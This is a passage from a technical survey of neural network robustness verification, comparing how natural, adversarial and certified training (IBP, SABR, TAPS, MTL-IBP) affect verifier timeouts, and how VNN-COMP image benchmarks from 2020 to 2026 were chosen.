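These zeros are averages over three training runs and cover whole test sets, so they don't have the sampling problem of the ten images in *CTBENCH*. They don't measure what an exact verifier could prove, but they show that it would have to search on every image for the TRADES-trained network, whereas one pass settles more than 95% of images for the IBP-trained MNIST network. Checking all 10,000 MNIST images this way took about 30 minutes.

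The output sets differ just as much. On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, their average size was 276 for the TRADES-trained network, 4.8 for the IBP-trained one and 1.9 for the set-based one. These sizes are for the computed enclosures, so they include both the real changes in the output and the slack.

Another result supports the earlier explanation that training with a bound also tightens it. With τ = 0, the loss does not penalise the size of the output set, yet one pass still certified 89.40% of MNIST images. Training with τ = 0 still differs from natural training because the centre of the zonotope depends on the relaxation. In the ReLU example above, the input is centred at 0, where the true output is 0, but the enclosure is centred at 0.25. Training therefore has to find weights for which the shifted centre gives the right label.

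### Natural training in the CORA benchmark

The CORA team also proposed a competition benchmark that includes naturally trained networks. It has nine networks, one for each combination of training method (standard, IBP or set-based) and dataset (MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10). Each has seven fully connected hidden layers of 250 ReLUs, or 1,750 ReLUs in total. The team chose a short time limit to encourage fast verification. The competition allowed at most six hours per benchmark, so the average limit for the 180 queries could not exceed two minutes.

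In the 2024 results of Brix and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 24 queries, found counterexamples for 134 and left 22 undecided. The published table doesn't separate the training methods, but we can still infer something about them from the totals.

If the queries are divided equally, each method has 60. If the naturally trained networks are also no more robust than the others, they have at least a third of the counterexamples. Then at least 45 of their 60 queries have counterexamples, and at most 15 are proved or undecided. Most of their queries therefore probably fail because the networks are not robust.

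The bound-trained networks don't look very robust in this benchmark either. The naturally trained ones account for at most 60 of the 134 counterexamples, so at least 74 of the 120 queries on the other networks also have one. The benchmark therefore mostly tests how quickly a tool can find counterexamples.

The eight tools proved similar numbers of queries, between 15 and 24. Marabou proved 22 without a graphics processor, only two fewer than α,β-CROWN. The provable queries seem to be easy for most tools, while 22 queries remained undecided by every tool within the time limit. The totals don't show whether the easy proofs come from the bound-trained networks and the timeouts from the naturally trained ones. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark was still in use in 2026.

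### When only a few pixels change

The advantage of certified training also depends on which input changes the query allows. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied queries in which a few pixels can take any value and the rest stay fixed. One image produces thousands of these queries, one for each choice of pixels, so they tested whether a verifier could reuse parts of earlier proofs.

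A verifier can store a box of hidden-layer values for which it has already proved that the label is correct. If the values in a new query all fall inside this box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. This works best when many queries leave the same neurons unstable. If each query has different unstable neurons, a box that covers all the queries has so many unstable neurons that the verifier probably can't prove anything about it.

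Das and colleagues trained fully connected networks with seven layers of 200 neurons on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. They used standard training, PGD, SABR, TAPS and two other certified methods: CURE, which targets several kinds of perturbation, and a defence against changes to small patches. For each of 100 images per network, they generated 1,000 queries in which 1 to 30 pixels were free to vary. They measured the share of neurons in each layer that were stable in at least a given fraction of an image's queries.

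As the required fraction rose, this share fell quickly in the first layer of most networks and more slowly in later layers. SABR and TAPS training kept the share high on MNIST even in the first layer. But on CIFAR-10, the naturally trained and PGD-trained networks also had many jointly stable neurons in early layers. Stored boxes still rarely covered new queries there, because the ranges of values varied too much.

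These counts show only that networks without certified training can also have many stable neurons when few pixels change. They don't measure how many neurons are stable in an ordinary robustness query.

In a second experiment, Das and colleagues measured how many queries a verifier could prove without splitting. They used 750,000 queries per network, based on ten images, to check robustness to changes in any three pixels. Many queries allowed more than three pixels to change at once, since proving robustness for a large set of pixels also proves it for every group of three within that set.

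| Training | MNIST, zonotopes | MNIST, intervals | CIFAR-10, zonotopes | CIFAR-10, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 96.5% | 89.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% |
| PGD | 92.6% | 86.7% | 58.1% | 14.4% |
| CURE | 44.5% | 31.5% | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Patch defence, three networks | 84.5–92.4% | 84.5–94.6% | 85.3–97.6% | 96.8–98.9% |

With zonotopes, the verifier proved more queries on the naturally trained MNIST network than on any of the others. On CIFAR-10, the certified networks were far easier to verify, as usual. The networks differed in size and design, so these percentages are not a controlled comparison of training methods, but they show that a naturally trained network can be easy to verify when the query allows few changes.

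The interval for a weighted sum in the first layer is roughly 30 times as wide as the average absolute weight if 30 MNIST pixels can take any value from 0 to 1, and up to roughly 157 times as wide if all 784 pixels can move by 0.1 in either direction. The narrower intervals in the first case leave fewer neurons unstable.

The table does not include SABR and TAPS networks. Das and colleagues excluded them because the verifier proved substantially fewer of these queries on them. Both methods train networks to withstand small changes to every pixel, and the benefit evidently did not carry over to large changes in a few pixels.

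### Not robust, or robust but unproved

A query can end without a proof either because the network isn't robust at that radius or because it is robust but too hard to verify in time. For a given image and network, let d be the distance to the nearest counterexample and r the largest radius at which the verifier can finish a proof in time. The verifier can prove robustness at radii up to r, but not between r and d, where the network is still robust, or at d and above, where no proof exists.

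Adversarial training increases d, but on large networks it seems to increase r much less. Certified training brings r close to d. The attacked accuracies in *CTBENCH* are enough to roughly divide the images for the PGD-trained networks.

| Dataset and radius | Misclassified without any change | Broken by an attack | Survived attacks, robustness unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.53% | 0.50% | 98.97% |
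| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.57% | 5.60% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 11.33% | 16.26% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.29% | 42.78% | 35.93% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 53.22% | 13.62% | 33.16% |

Most images are in the last column for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius. Most are not robust for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and for TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet images fail mainly because they are misclassified even without a perturbation. The TRADES-trained SVHN network resembles the first group, with 78.34% of images surviving attacks at radius 0.01.

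The attacks may have missed counterexamples for some images in the last column, though probably for only a few on MNIST at radius 0.1. In Tjeng and colleagues' comparison, the verifier proved robustness for about 97% of the images that survived PGD on the adversarially trained network, and found counterexamples for only about 0.1%. The verifier is therefore the main obstacle for PGD-trained networks on MNIST at 0.1, and probably also on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At larger radii, attacks can miss more counterexamples.

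At the usual radii, the main problem with naturally trained networks is more often a lack of robustness. Kolter and Wong found that PGD attacks succeeded on about 82% of test images at radius 0.1 on a naturally trained MNIST network, though this was a single small network and others may be more resistant. On SVHN at radius 0.01, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports a PGD error rate of 94.14% for a naturally trained network and 32.46% for an IBP-trained one. Even a perfect verifier could have certified less than 6% of images on the naturally trained SVHN network.

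At smaller radii, naturally trained networks are robust on more images, and the limits of the verifier matter more. Kolter and Wong's bound proved robustness only up to a radius of about 0.007 on the naturally trained MNIST network. For instance, an image whose nearest counterexample is at distance 0.05 would be robust at a radius of 0.03, but this bound would usually fail to prove it. An exact verifier could prove robustness at larger radii by splitting cases, though how much larger depends on the network's size and the time limit.

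Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, tested fully connected CIFAR-10 networks of about 191,000 parameters. Using bounds from the α,β-CROWN family, they verified 82% of sampled images on the naturally trained network at radius 0.001, 55% at 0.002, 13% at 0.004 and none at 0.008 (about 2/255). They don't say how many of the other images had counterexamples, so the fall could come from more images having counterexamples or from the verifier failing to decide more of them.

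Their other results call for caution. On the IBP-trained MNIST network, the verified share rose from 18% at radius 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. This can't be right, because a proof at the larger radius also covers the smaller one, and with 512 images per test, the difference is too large to be chance. On CIFAR-10, they verified 94% of images at radius 0.001 on the PGD-trained network, far more than such a small fully connected network is likely to classify correctly. They may have counted every image on which the network's answer stayed the same, even if it was wrong. They also report that IBP training was no better than natural training on CIFAR-10, whereas *CTBENCH* certified 56% of images at a similar radius, so their IBP training probably didn't work well.

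## Accurate certified networks on which verifiers time out again

In *CTBENCH*, PGD training produced accurate CIFAR-10 networks without robustness proofs, while networks trained with IBP were provable but much less accurate. Newer certified methods fall between the two. They give the computed bound less weight in the loss, which recovers much of the accuracy but leaves more slack in the bounds for the verifier to resolve. On the most accurate of these networks, verifiers again time out on many queries.

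### Losses between an attack and a bound

SABR applies IBP only to a small box, of radius λε, around the input that a PGD attack finds. The small network from Bunel and colleagues shows the effect. Its output is y = −a − b, where a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and both inputs lie between −2 and 2. The true minimum of y is −4, reached for example at the corner (2, 2). Suppose the attack finds this corner and the small box must stay inside the original one.

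| λ | Range of each input in the small box | IBP's lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2, 2] | −8 |
| 0.75 | [−1, 2] | −6 |
| 0.5 | [0, 2] | −4 |

At λ = 0.5, b is always zero in the small box, so IBP gives the exact minimum. The loss then contains no slack for training to remove. But the verifier must cover the whole box, where IBP still gives −8, so it needs a split or a tighter relaxation.

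TAPS splits the network in two. It uses IBP on the early layers to get a box of possible hidden values, then runs PGD within that box on the remaining layers. Mao and colleagues explain that the two errors partly cancel, because IBP overestimates the range of hidden values while PGD may miss the worst point in it. The error from IBP grows exponentially with depth, so not using IBP on the last few layers removes much of it. TAPS also runs a separate attack for each wrong label, since a proof must rule out all of them.

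On the small network above, TAPS would gain nothing if it split the network right after the ReLUs. The attack could set a = 4 and b = 4 together, although no real input produces both, and would reach −8 just as IBP does. TAPS avoids only the slack that IBP would add after the split. STAPS runs TAPS on SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP keeps the full box and the full network, and weights the IBP loss by τ and the PGD loss by 1 − τ. For a classifier with two labels, the usual loss at margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^m) as m increases. If the attack leaves a margin of 2 and IBP's bound on the margin is −6, the rates are 0.12 and 1.00. With τ = 0.5, a small increase in IBP's margin then lowers the combined loss about eight times as much as an equal increase in the attacked margin. With τ = 0.002, the increase in the attacked margin lowers it about 60 times as much. Even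 a τ this small can matter, because a change in the network's weights may move a loose bound much further than it moves the real margin.

For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, two of the methods weaken the bound's influence further. SABR shrinks the interval after every ReLU by a fixed factor, and MTL-IBP uses a larger radius for its attack than for its IBP bound.

### More accuracy, more undecided images

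The difference between attacked and certified accuracy roughly measures how many images the verifier leaves undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Mao and colleagues attacked the certified networks with both PGD and the branch-and-bound attack in MN-BaB, so the undecided images should rarely have counterexamples that are easy to find. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with plain IBP for comparison.

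| Training | Accuracy on unchanged images, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Undecided, 2/255 | Accuracy on unchanged images, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Undecided, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 0.11% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 0.20% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 1.35% | 49.96% | 35.25% | 0.44% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 1.88% | 51.49% | 35.11% | 0.43% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 1.95% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 0.77% |
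| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 3.28% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 0.61% |

At 2/255, networks with higher accuracy on unchanged images also have a larger share of undecided images. MTL-IBP recovers about half of the accuracy that IBP training loses relative to PGD and raises certified accuracy by 8.4 points, but its undecided share is 30 times that of the IBP-trained network. At 1,000 seconds each, its 328 undecided images take about 91 hours on one machine, compared with 3 hours for the 11 on the IBP-trained network.

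The MTL-IBP network is still far easier to verify than a PGD-trained one, since the verifier proved it robust on 95% of the images for which attacks failed.

The newer losses gain much less at 8/255, where they raise accuracy on unchanged images by up to 5.8 points but hardly change certified accuracy. On MNIST, the five methods are within about a third of a point of each other in certified accuracy at both radii. On TinyImageNet at radius 1/255, MTL-IBP again reaches much higher certified accuracy than IBP (27.73% compared with 19.82%), with 0.76% of images left undecided.

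Propagation tightness is the true width of the output box divided by the width IBP computes. Its relationship to certified accuracy also differs between small and large radii. At the small radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found a perfect negative correlation, and the networks with the highest certified accuracy had a tightness close to zero. At radii of 0.3 and 8/255, all the networks were much tighter and the relationship was unclear. Networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy, and the loosest network did not always have the highest.

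A loss that demands less tightness restricts the weights less, which lets the network become more robust. At small radii, an exact verifier can remove enough of the remaining slack to prove that robustness. This explains the correlation there, even though loose bounds do not themselves help a verifier. At a large radius, many more neurons can switch between active and inactive within the input box, so splitting probably can't make up for loose bounds as often.

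The advantage of the newer methods therefore depends on having an exact verifier. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retrained CIFAR-10 networks using published settings and certified them with CROWN bounds alone, without splitting. At 2/255, they certified 53.21% of images on the IBP-trained network, 50.09% on the MTL-IBP network and 46.29% on the SABR network. Accuracy under attack was 57.50%, 68.76% and 64.06%, respectively. Without splitting, the IBP-trained network had the highest certified accuracy of the three, although it was the least robust under attack.

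Some images are hard to certify whichever certified training method is used. Mao and colleagues took six certified MNIST networks, including one trained with CROWN-IBP, and counted how many could be certified on each image at radius 0.1. All six were certified on 9,743 of the 10,000 images, and none on 93. If failures were independent across networks, the expected numbers would be 9,062 and almost zero. A better loss or a longer search can therefore change the result only for a fairly small group of images.

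### Six networks and 60,000 queries

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built the Challenging Certified Training benchmark for the 2026 competition from six MTL-IBP networks on which verification had become slow again. The networks were trained with CTRAIN, Kaulen and Hoos's open-source library for certified training. For each dataset and radius, one network has the standard seven-layer design and the other is a wider version. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of this table is calculated from the results in Ladner and colleagues' report.

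| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified | Timed out | Timeouts among queries not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 9.1% |
| | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 3.6% |
| | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 3.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 7.8% |
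| | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 12.4% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and these timeouts add up to about 35 days of computation on one machine. The standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 is more accurate than the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* and has higher certified accuracy, but its undecided share is twice as large. This comparison is approximate because the verifiers and machines were different.

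α,β-CROWN timed out on eleven times as many queries for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 as at 8/255. Part of the difference comes from quick refutations, since about 64% of the queries at 8/255 ended with a misclassified image or a counterexample, compared with 25% at 2/255. Among the remaining queries, the timeout rate was only about five times as high at 2/255 as at 8/255.

At 2/255, the wide network classifies more unchanged images correctly than the standard one, but its certified accuracy is 5.76 points lower. Timeouts could explain all of this difference. If every timed-out image were robust, true robust accuracy would be 74.61% on the wide network and 72.62% on the standard one. The wide network's timeout rate is 7.75 points higher, so if the same proportion of timed-out images is robust on both networks, the wide network is more robust when that proportion exceeds 5.76/7.75, or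 about 74%.

The refuted queries don't suggest that the wide network is less robust. On the standard network, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for correctly classified images that make up about 10.9% of the test set, compared with about 10.8% on the wide one. Including misclassified images raises these shares to 27.4% and 25.4%.

Width may not be the only reason for the extra timeouts. Kaulen and colleagues also tuned MTL-IBP networks of several widths for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and verified them with a limit of 300 seconds. The wide networks took 14.0 seconds per image on average, while networks with a quarter as many filters in each convolutional layer took 16.6. The wide network in the benchmark may also have been trained with less emphasis on the bound, which would fit its higher accuracy on unchanged images, but the competition report does not list the training settings.

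### The competition results on 60 of these queries

For each network, Kaulen sampled two queries that had taken α,β-CROWN up to 10 seconds, two that had taken between 10 and 100 seconds, three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. Queries that had timed out therefore make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original queries. The competition's six-hour limit left an average of six minutes per query, about a third of the time allowed in the original runs.

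| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Solved, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Ladner and colleagues also list three entrants, ACT, CORA and Agate, that solved none of the queries. α,β-CROWN had solved 42 of the 60 in the original runs with its standard settings, so its 38 in the competition, where it had less time, is about what one would expect. The totals don't show whether any tool solved one of the 18 queries that had originally timed out.

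The tools differ mainly in how many queries they proved. Vibecheck, which was written at Stony Brook University over two months with an AI coding tool, came within five proofs of α,β-CROWN's total. PyRAT, a largely zonotope-based verifier from the French research organisation CEA, found almost as many counterexamples as the leaders but proved only six queries.

SuperSimple is a basic tool that Kaulen entered as a baseline. It runs PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and never splits a query. It found as many counterexamples as any other tool but didn't prove any queries. This suggests that nearly all the provable queries in this sample need to be split, although SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may have prevented some proofs.

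α,β-CROWN's branch and bound produced 27 more proofs than SuperSimple but no more counterexamples. If the queries that timed out are like those 27, most of their images are robust, and the wide CIFAR-10 network could well be at least as robust as the standard one. This is weak evidence, since a query may also time out because its counterexample is unusually hard to find.

### How much weight to give the bound

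Training a certified network requires choosing how strongly the loss should depend on the bound. Kaulen and colleagues examined this choice by trying 300 combinations of settings for each method, dataset and radius. They kept the networks that no other network from the same method matched or beat on both certified accuracy and accuracy on unchanged images. They used bounds that are quick to compute during the search and ran α,β-CROWN only on some of the best networks. These are examples for CIFAR-10.

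| Method and radius | Setting | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | τ = 0.001 | 81.54% | 62.82% |
| | τ = 0.002 | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | τ = 0.216 | 58.82% | 32.55% |
| | τ = 0.5 | 55.03% | 34.72% |
| SABR, 2/255 | λ = 0.012 | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| | λ = 0.029 | 79.90% | 64.49% |
| SABR, 8/255 | λ = 0.336 | 58.12% | 31.55% |
| | λ = 0.5 | 54.93% | 34.96% |

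In each pair, the larger value gives higher certified accuracy and lower accuracy on unchanged images. The best values are far larger at 8/255 than at 2/255, by a factor of more than 100 for MTL-IBP. At 2/255, the best losses are close to the pure adversarial training loss, which helps explain why more queries time out there. Some of the best values are at the edge of the search range (0.001 to 0.5), so better ones may lie outside it.

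τ and λ are not the only settings that matter. Another SABR network at 2/255 had the same λ of 0.012 but only 60.03% certified accuracy, with 83.10% accuracy on unchanged images. It was trained at a smaller radius and with a different learning rate. Plain IBP training has a similar choice, because it can mix the IBP loss with the loss on unchanged images. Kaulen and colleagues found that earlier work had often given the loss on unchanged images too little weight.

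Small differences between these figures may be due to chance, since results varied by up to half a percentage point between training runs. The figures are also somewhat too high because the main experiments, like most earlier work, chose settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images, every method did worse at 2/255.

Verification time is the third factor in the choice. The table below gives the average time per query over the selected networks for each method, with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

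| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 7.4 s | 13.7 s | 16.3 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 27.1 s | 9.1 s | 15.1 s |
| MTL-IBP | 47.4 s | 11.7 s | 37.4 s |
| SABR | 52.0 s | 15.5 s | 45.7 s |

At 2/255, verifying all 10,000 images on one MTL-IBP network takes about five and a half days. The search over 300 settings took 237 hours, less than an hour per setting, so verifying a network takes well over a hundred times as long as training it. For the bound-trained MNIST network of Tjeng and colleagues, verification and training took roughly the same time.

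At 8/255, IBP networks are no longer clearly faster to verify. The search favoured IBP networks whose loss also heavily weighted unchanged images, which may have left more slack than pure IBP training would. The name of a training method is therefore not enough to predict how quickly a verifier will finish.

A few slow queries account for most of the time. When Kaulen and colleagues reduced the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the total time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but the reductions here are about sixfold and sevenfold. Certified accuracy was lower with the shorter limit, but mostly the same networks came out best. On TinyImageNet, a limit of 250 seconds was enough to give mostly the same best networks.

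Quickly computed bounds alone are less reliable for choosing between networks. Among the best MTL-IBP networks, the rank correlation between CROWN bounds and exact verification was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255. Each figure comes from about a dozen networks or fewer, which the search had already selected for doing well under quickly computed bounds.

Kaulen and colleagues argue that research should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 may be as robust as the standard one, but with 1,000 seconds per image, verifiers can prove robustness for 576 fewer test images. A user who needs those proofs would do better with the standard network, while one who cares mainly about accuracy on unchanged images might still prefer the wide one.

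## Which networks enter the verification competition

People who propose benchmarks for VNN-COMP also have to consider how long their networks take to verify. The results don't show which tool is better if nearly every proof times out, as on a large PGD-trained classifier, or if most tools finish within seconds, as on an IBP-trained one. Proposers therefore try to get queries of medium difficulty by adjusting the training method, the radius or the network size, or by discarding queries that are too easy or too hard.

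### Six hours per benchmark

The rules limit the total time allowed for a benchmark's queries to six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded this in 2026. At the 1,000 seconds per image that Mao and colleagues used in *CTBENCH*, six hours covers only 21 images.

Suppose a proposer picked 21 random MNIST images and a perturbation radius of 0.1. A good verifier would probably prove the IBP-trained network in *CTBENCH* robust on 20 or 21 of them. On the PGD-trained network, it would probably earn points only for images that the network already misclassifies or that an attack can make it misclassify, which are about 1% of the test set.

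A timeout earns no points. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives all benchmarks equal weight. In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, seven tools got 100 on a benchmark about predicting the remaining life of mechanical parts because they all solved all 62 queries. In a benchmark on traffic signs, no tool proved anything, but α,β-CROWN got 100 for finding counterexamples to 36 of the 45 queries, and PyRAT got 2.8 for finding one.

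In 2021, a tool got only one point for a counterexample that a simple attack could also find (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*). The 2022 rules gave ten points for every correct answer, so it was up to proposers to keep easy counterexamples from dominating a benchmark.

Since 2024, tool authors have also voted on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the participants enter the regular track, and the others enter an extended track if they have at least one vote. Every benchmark has had at least one vote each year, so the vote has only decided the track. Tool authors have a reason to vote for benchmarks their tools can handle, but some hard ones still enter the regular track. The traffic-sign benchmark was in it in 2026, although only three of the 13 tools solved any of its queries.

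Many of those who propose benchmarks also enter verification tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe for 2026, including CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, ViT and YOLO.

### The image benchmarks from 2020 to 2026

This table lists the main image benchmarks with the year each one first appeared.

| Benchmark | Training | Radius and choice of queries |
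|---|---|---|
| MNIST_FC, 2020 | Not stated | 0.03 and 0.05 in 2021; correctly classified images |
| CIFAR-10 set, 2020 | COLT (two networks); adversarial (one, added in 2021) | 2/255 and 8/255; correctly classified images among the first 100 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNets, 2021 | Adversarial | 2/255 or 1/255, depending on the network; no images that PGD can break |
| OVAL21, 2021 | Robust, apparently certified | A separate radius for each image, up to 16/255 |
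| ERAN, 2021 | Standard | 0.015 and 0.012; correctly classified images |
| Marabou CIFAR-10, 2021 | No robust method mentioned | 0.012 and 0.024; correctly classified images, one wrong label per query |
| SRI ResNet A and B, 2022 | Adversarial, with a weaker attack for A | Random sampling until there were 72 queries |
| CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | Adversarial and CROWN-IBP losses combined | 1/255; no images that CROWN can prove |
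| ViT, 2023 | PGD; PGD with a small IBP term | 1/255; no images that PGD can break or a CROWN-like bound can easily prove |
| YOLO, 2023 | Adversarial, with l1 regularisation | No filter described |
| CORA, 2024 | Standard, IBP and set-based | Short time limits; no filter described |
| Challenging Certified Training, 2026 | MTL-IBP | 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255; sampled by α,β-CROWN's solving time |

SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London, supplied the three fully connected MNIST networks for the first competition, which have two, four and six layers of 256 ReLUs. Bak and colleagues don't state how the group trained them. The perturbation radii are well below the 0.1 or more common for robustly trained MNIST networks. This is consistent with ordinary training but doesn't prove it.

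The first CIFAR-10 set included two small convolutional networks trained with the certified method COLT. The organisers kept this benchmark as an unscored extra in 2021 and 2022 to measure progress, and added a larger, adversarially trained network. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* that by 2022 so few queries remained unsolved that the set had become a poor measure of further progress.

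The α,β-CROWN team used the radius to control the difficulty of the two residual networks of 2021. The team trained both adversarially at radius 2/255, where plain CROWN bounds verified 26.88% of test images on the smaller network but only 0.24% on the larger one. The team kept 2/255 for the smaller network and chose 1/255 for the larger one, which raised the share CROWN verified there to 23.28%.

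The MN-BaB team proposed the SRI ResNets to test the effect of training, after observing that no earlier benchmark allowed a direct comparison of training methods. They trained the same residual architecture twice, once with a weaker attack and once with a stronger one, as described in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). Both networks were trained adversarially, so the comparison covers only the strength of the attack.

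YOLO is a simplified object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels. For each of 13 × 13 grid cells, it predicts five boxes that might contain an object. The proposers trained it with l1 regularisation, which Xiao and colleagues had found to make adversarially trained networks much faster to verify. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence, which is a fairly weak requirement with 845 boxes. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 queries, and no tool found a counterexample.

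### A different radius for every image

OVAL21 has three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs each. Bak and colleagues describe the networks only as "robustly trained" at radius 2/255, but they cite the same work for the training and for some of the bounds used to set the radii, which suggests certified training.

The OVAL team argued that with one fixed radius, some queries are easy for every tool and others are impossible for all of them. For each image, they therefore ran two binary searches, one for the largest radius at which an attack fails and one for the smallest radius at which a linear relaxation can no longer prove robustness. If ε₁ is the smaller result and ε₂ the larger, the query's radius is

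ε = ε₁/3 + 2ε₂/3.

Suppose the relaxation stops working at 0.006 and the attack starts to succeed at 0.018. The radius is then 0.002 + 0.012 = 0.014. Neither quick method can settle this query, so it needs an exact verifier.

This procedure largely hides how training affects provable robustness. On another network, the relaxation might stop working at 0.001 and the attack might start to succeed at 0.004, so the procedure would choose a radius of 0.003. Robustness is provable up to a radius six times as large on the first network, but both queries lie two-thirds of the way between the radius where quick proofs fail and the radius where attacks succeed. A tool could therefore solve equal numbers of queries on the two networks even though they are not equally easy to verify at the same radius.

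### CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet: training for medium difficulty

The α,β-CROWN team wanted larger networks for the 2022 competition, so they trained four residual networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, and one on TinyImageNet. Pure CROWN-IBP training gave low accuracy and networks that IBP could easily verify, which the team called "not ideal for competition purposes". Pure adversarial training "leads to unverifiable models". The team therefore combined the two losses. IBP alone could not verify the networks trained this way, but α,β-CROWN could prove more images robust on them than on the networks from pure CROWN-IBP training.

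The team chose a certified loss partly because verifiers failed on networks trained without it, and weakened the loss partly because networks trained with it alone were too easy to verify. These choices are direct evidence that the difference in verification time between training methods influenced which networks entered the competition.

The exact mixture is less clear. Müller and colleagues list the weights as 0.05:0.95 for two of the networks and 0.01:0.99 for the other three, naming the adversarial loss first, which would give the bound nearly all the weight. But the TinyImageNet network classifies 35.04% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 26.77% for the IBP-trained network in *CTBENCH*, and CROWN verifies only 62% of the images that survive PGD. The two networks have different designs, but these results look more like those of a network trained with little weight on the bound,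 so the weights may be listed in the opposite order.

To judge the difficulty, the team ran a PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts, then computed plain CROWN bounds. We can use their figures, and similar ones for the 2021 networks, to calculate how many images neither method decides.

| Network | Training | Misclassified | Broken by PGD | Proved by CROWN | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
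| CIFAR-10 ResNet-2B, 2/255 | Adversarial | 30.75% | 14.43% | 26.88% | 27.94% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-4B, 2/255 | Adversarial | 22.80% | 15.79% | 0.24% | 61.17% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-4B, 1/255 | Adversarial | 22.80% | 7.45% | 23.28% | 46.47% |
| CIFAR-100 small, 1/255 | Combined | 48.39% | 13.69% | 20.14% | 17.78% |
| CIFAR-100 medium, 1/255 | Combined | 45.43% | 14.15% | 29.08% | 11.34% |
| CIFAR-100 large, 1/255 | Combined | 46.76% | 13.93% | 29.89% | 9.42% |
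| CIFAR-100 super, 1/255 | Combined | 46.05% | 15.12% | 27.53% | 11.30% |
| TinyImageNet medium, 1/255 | Combined | 64.96% | 13.19% | 13.51% | 8.34% |

Without a filter, only about 11 of every 100 queries on the medium CIFAR-100 network would need more than these two quick methods. In 2022, the team therefore used only images from the last column of percentages. That column covers less than an eighth of the test set for three of the four CIFAR-100 networks and for the TinyImageNet network.

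The benchmarks still in use in 2026 keep the medium and large CIFAR-100 networks and the TinyImageNet network, with 200 queries per dataset and 100 seconds for each. Their filter is slightly different. The team again removed every image that CROWN can prove, but for CIFAR-100 they kept about 18% of queries with known counterexamples so that false proofs could be detected. They filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way.

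SuperSimple, the baseline tool that never splits a query, shows the effect of this filter. In 2026 it found counterexamples to 33 CIFAR-100 queries and 35 TinyImageNet queries, almost as many as the best tools, but proved nothing on either benchmark. The filter should rule out proofs with CROWN. SuperSimple also tries the tighter α-CROWN bounds, which could have proved some of the remaining queries, but it may have run out of time.

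The CROWN filter also removes much of the benefit of certified training. CROWN-IBP training tightens the bounds, and on the medium CIFAR-100 network, plain CROWN proves 72% of the images that survive PGD. The filter excludes these images, on which the training worked best, so tools get only those whose bounds are still too loose for a quick proof.

### ViT: removing easy proofs and counterexamples

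The α,β-CROWN team made the two vision transformers in the ViT benchmark unusually small because transformers are hard to verify. The models have two and three layers, with three attention heads each. The team also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values separately for each input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed values after training.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
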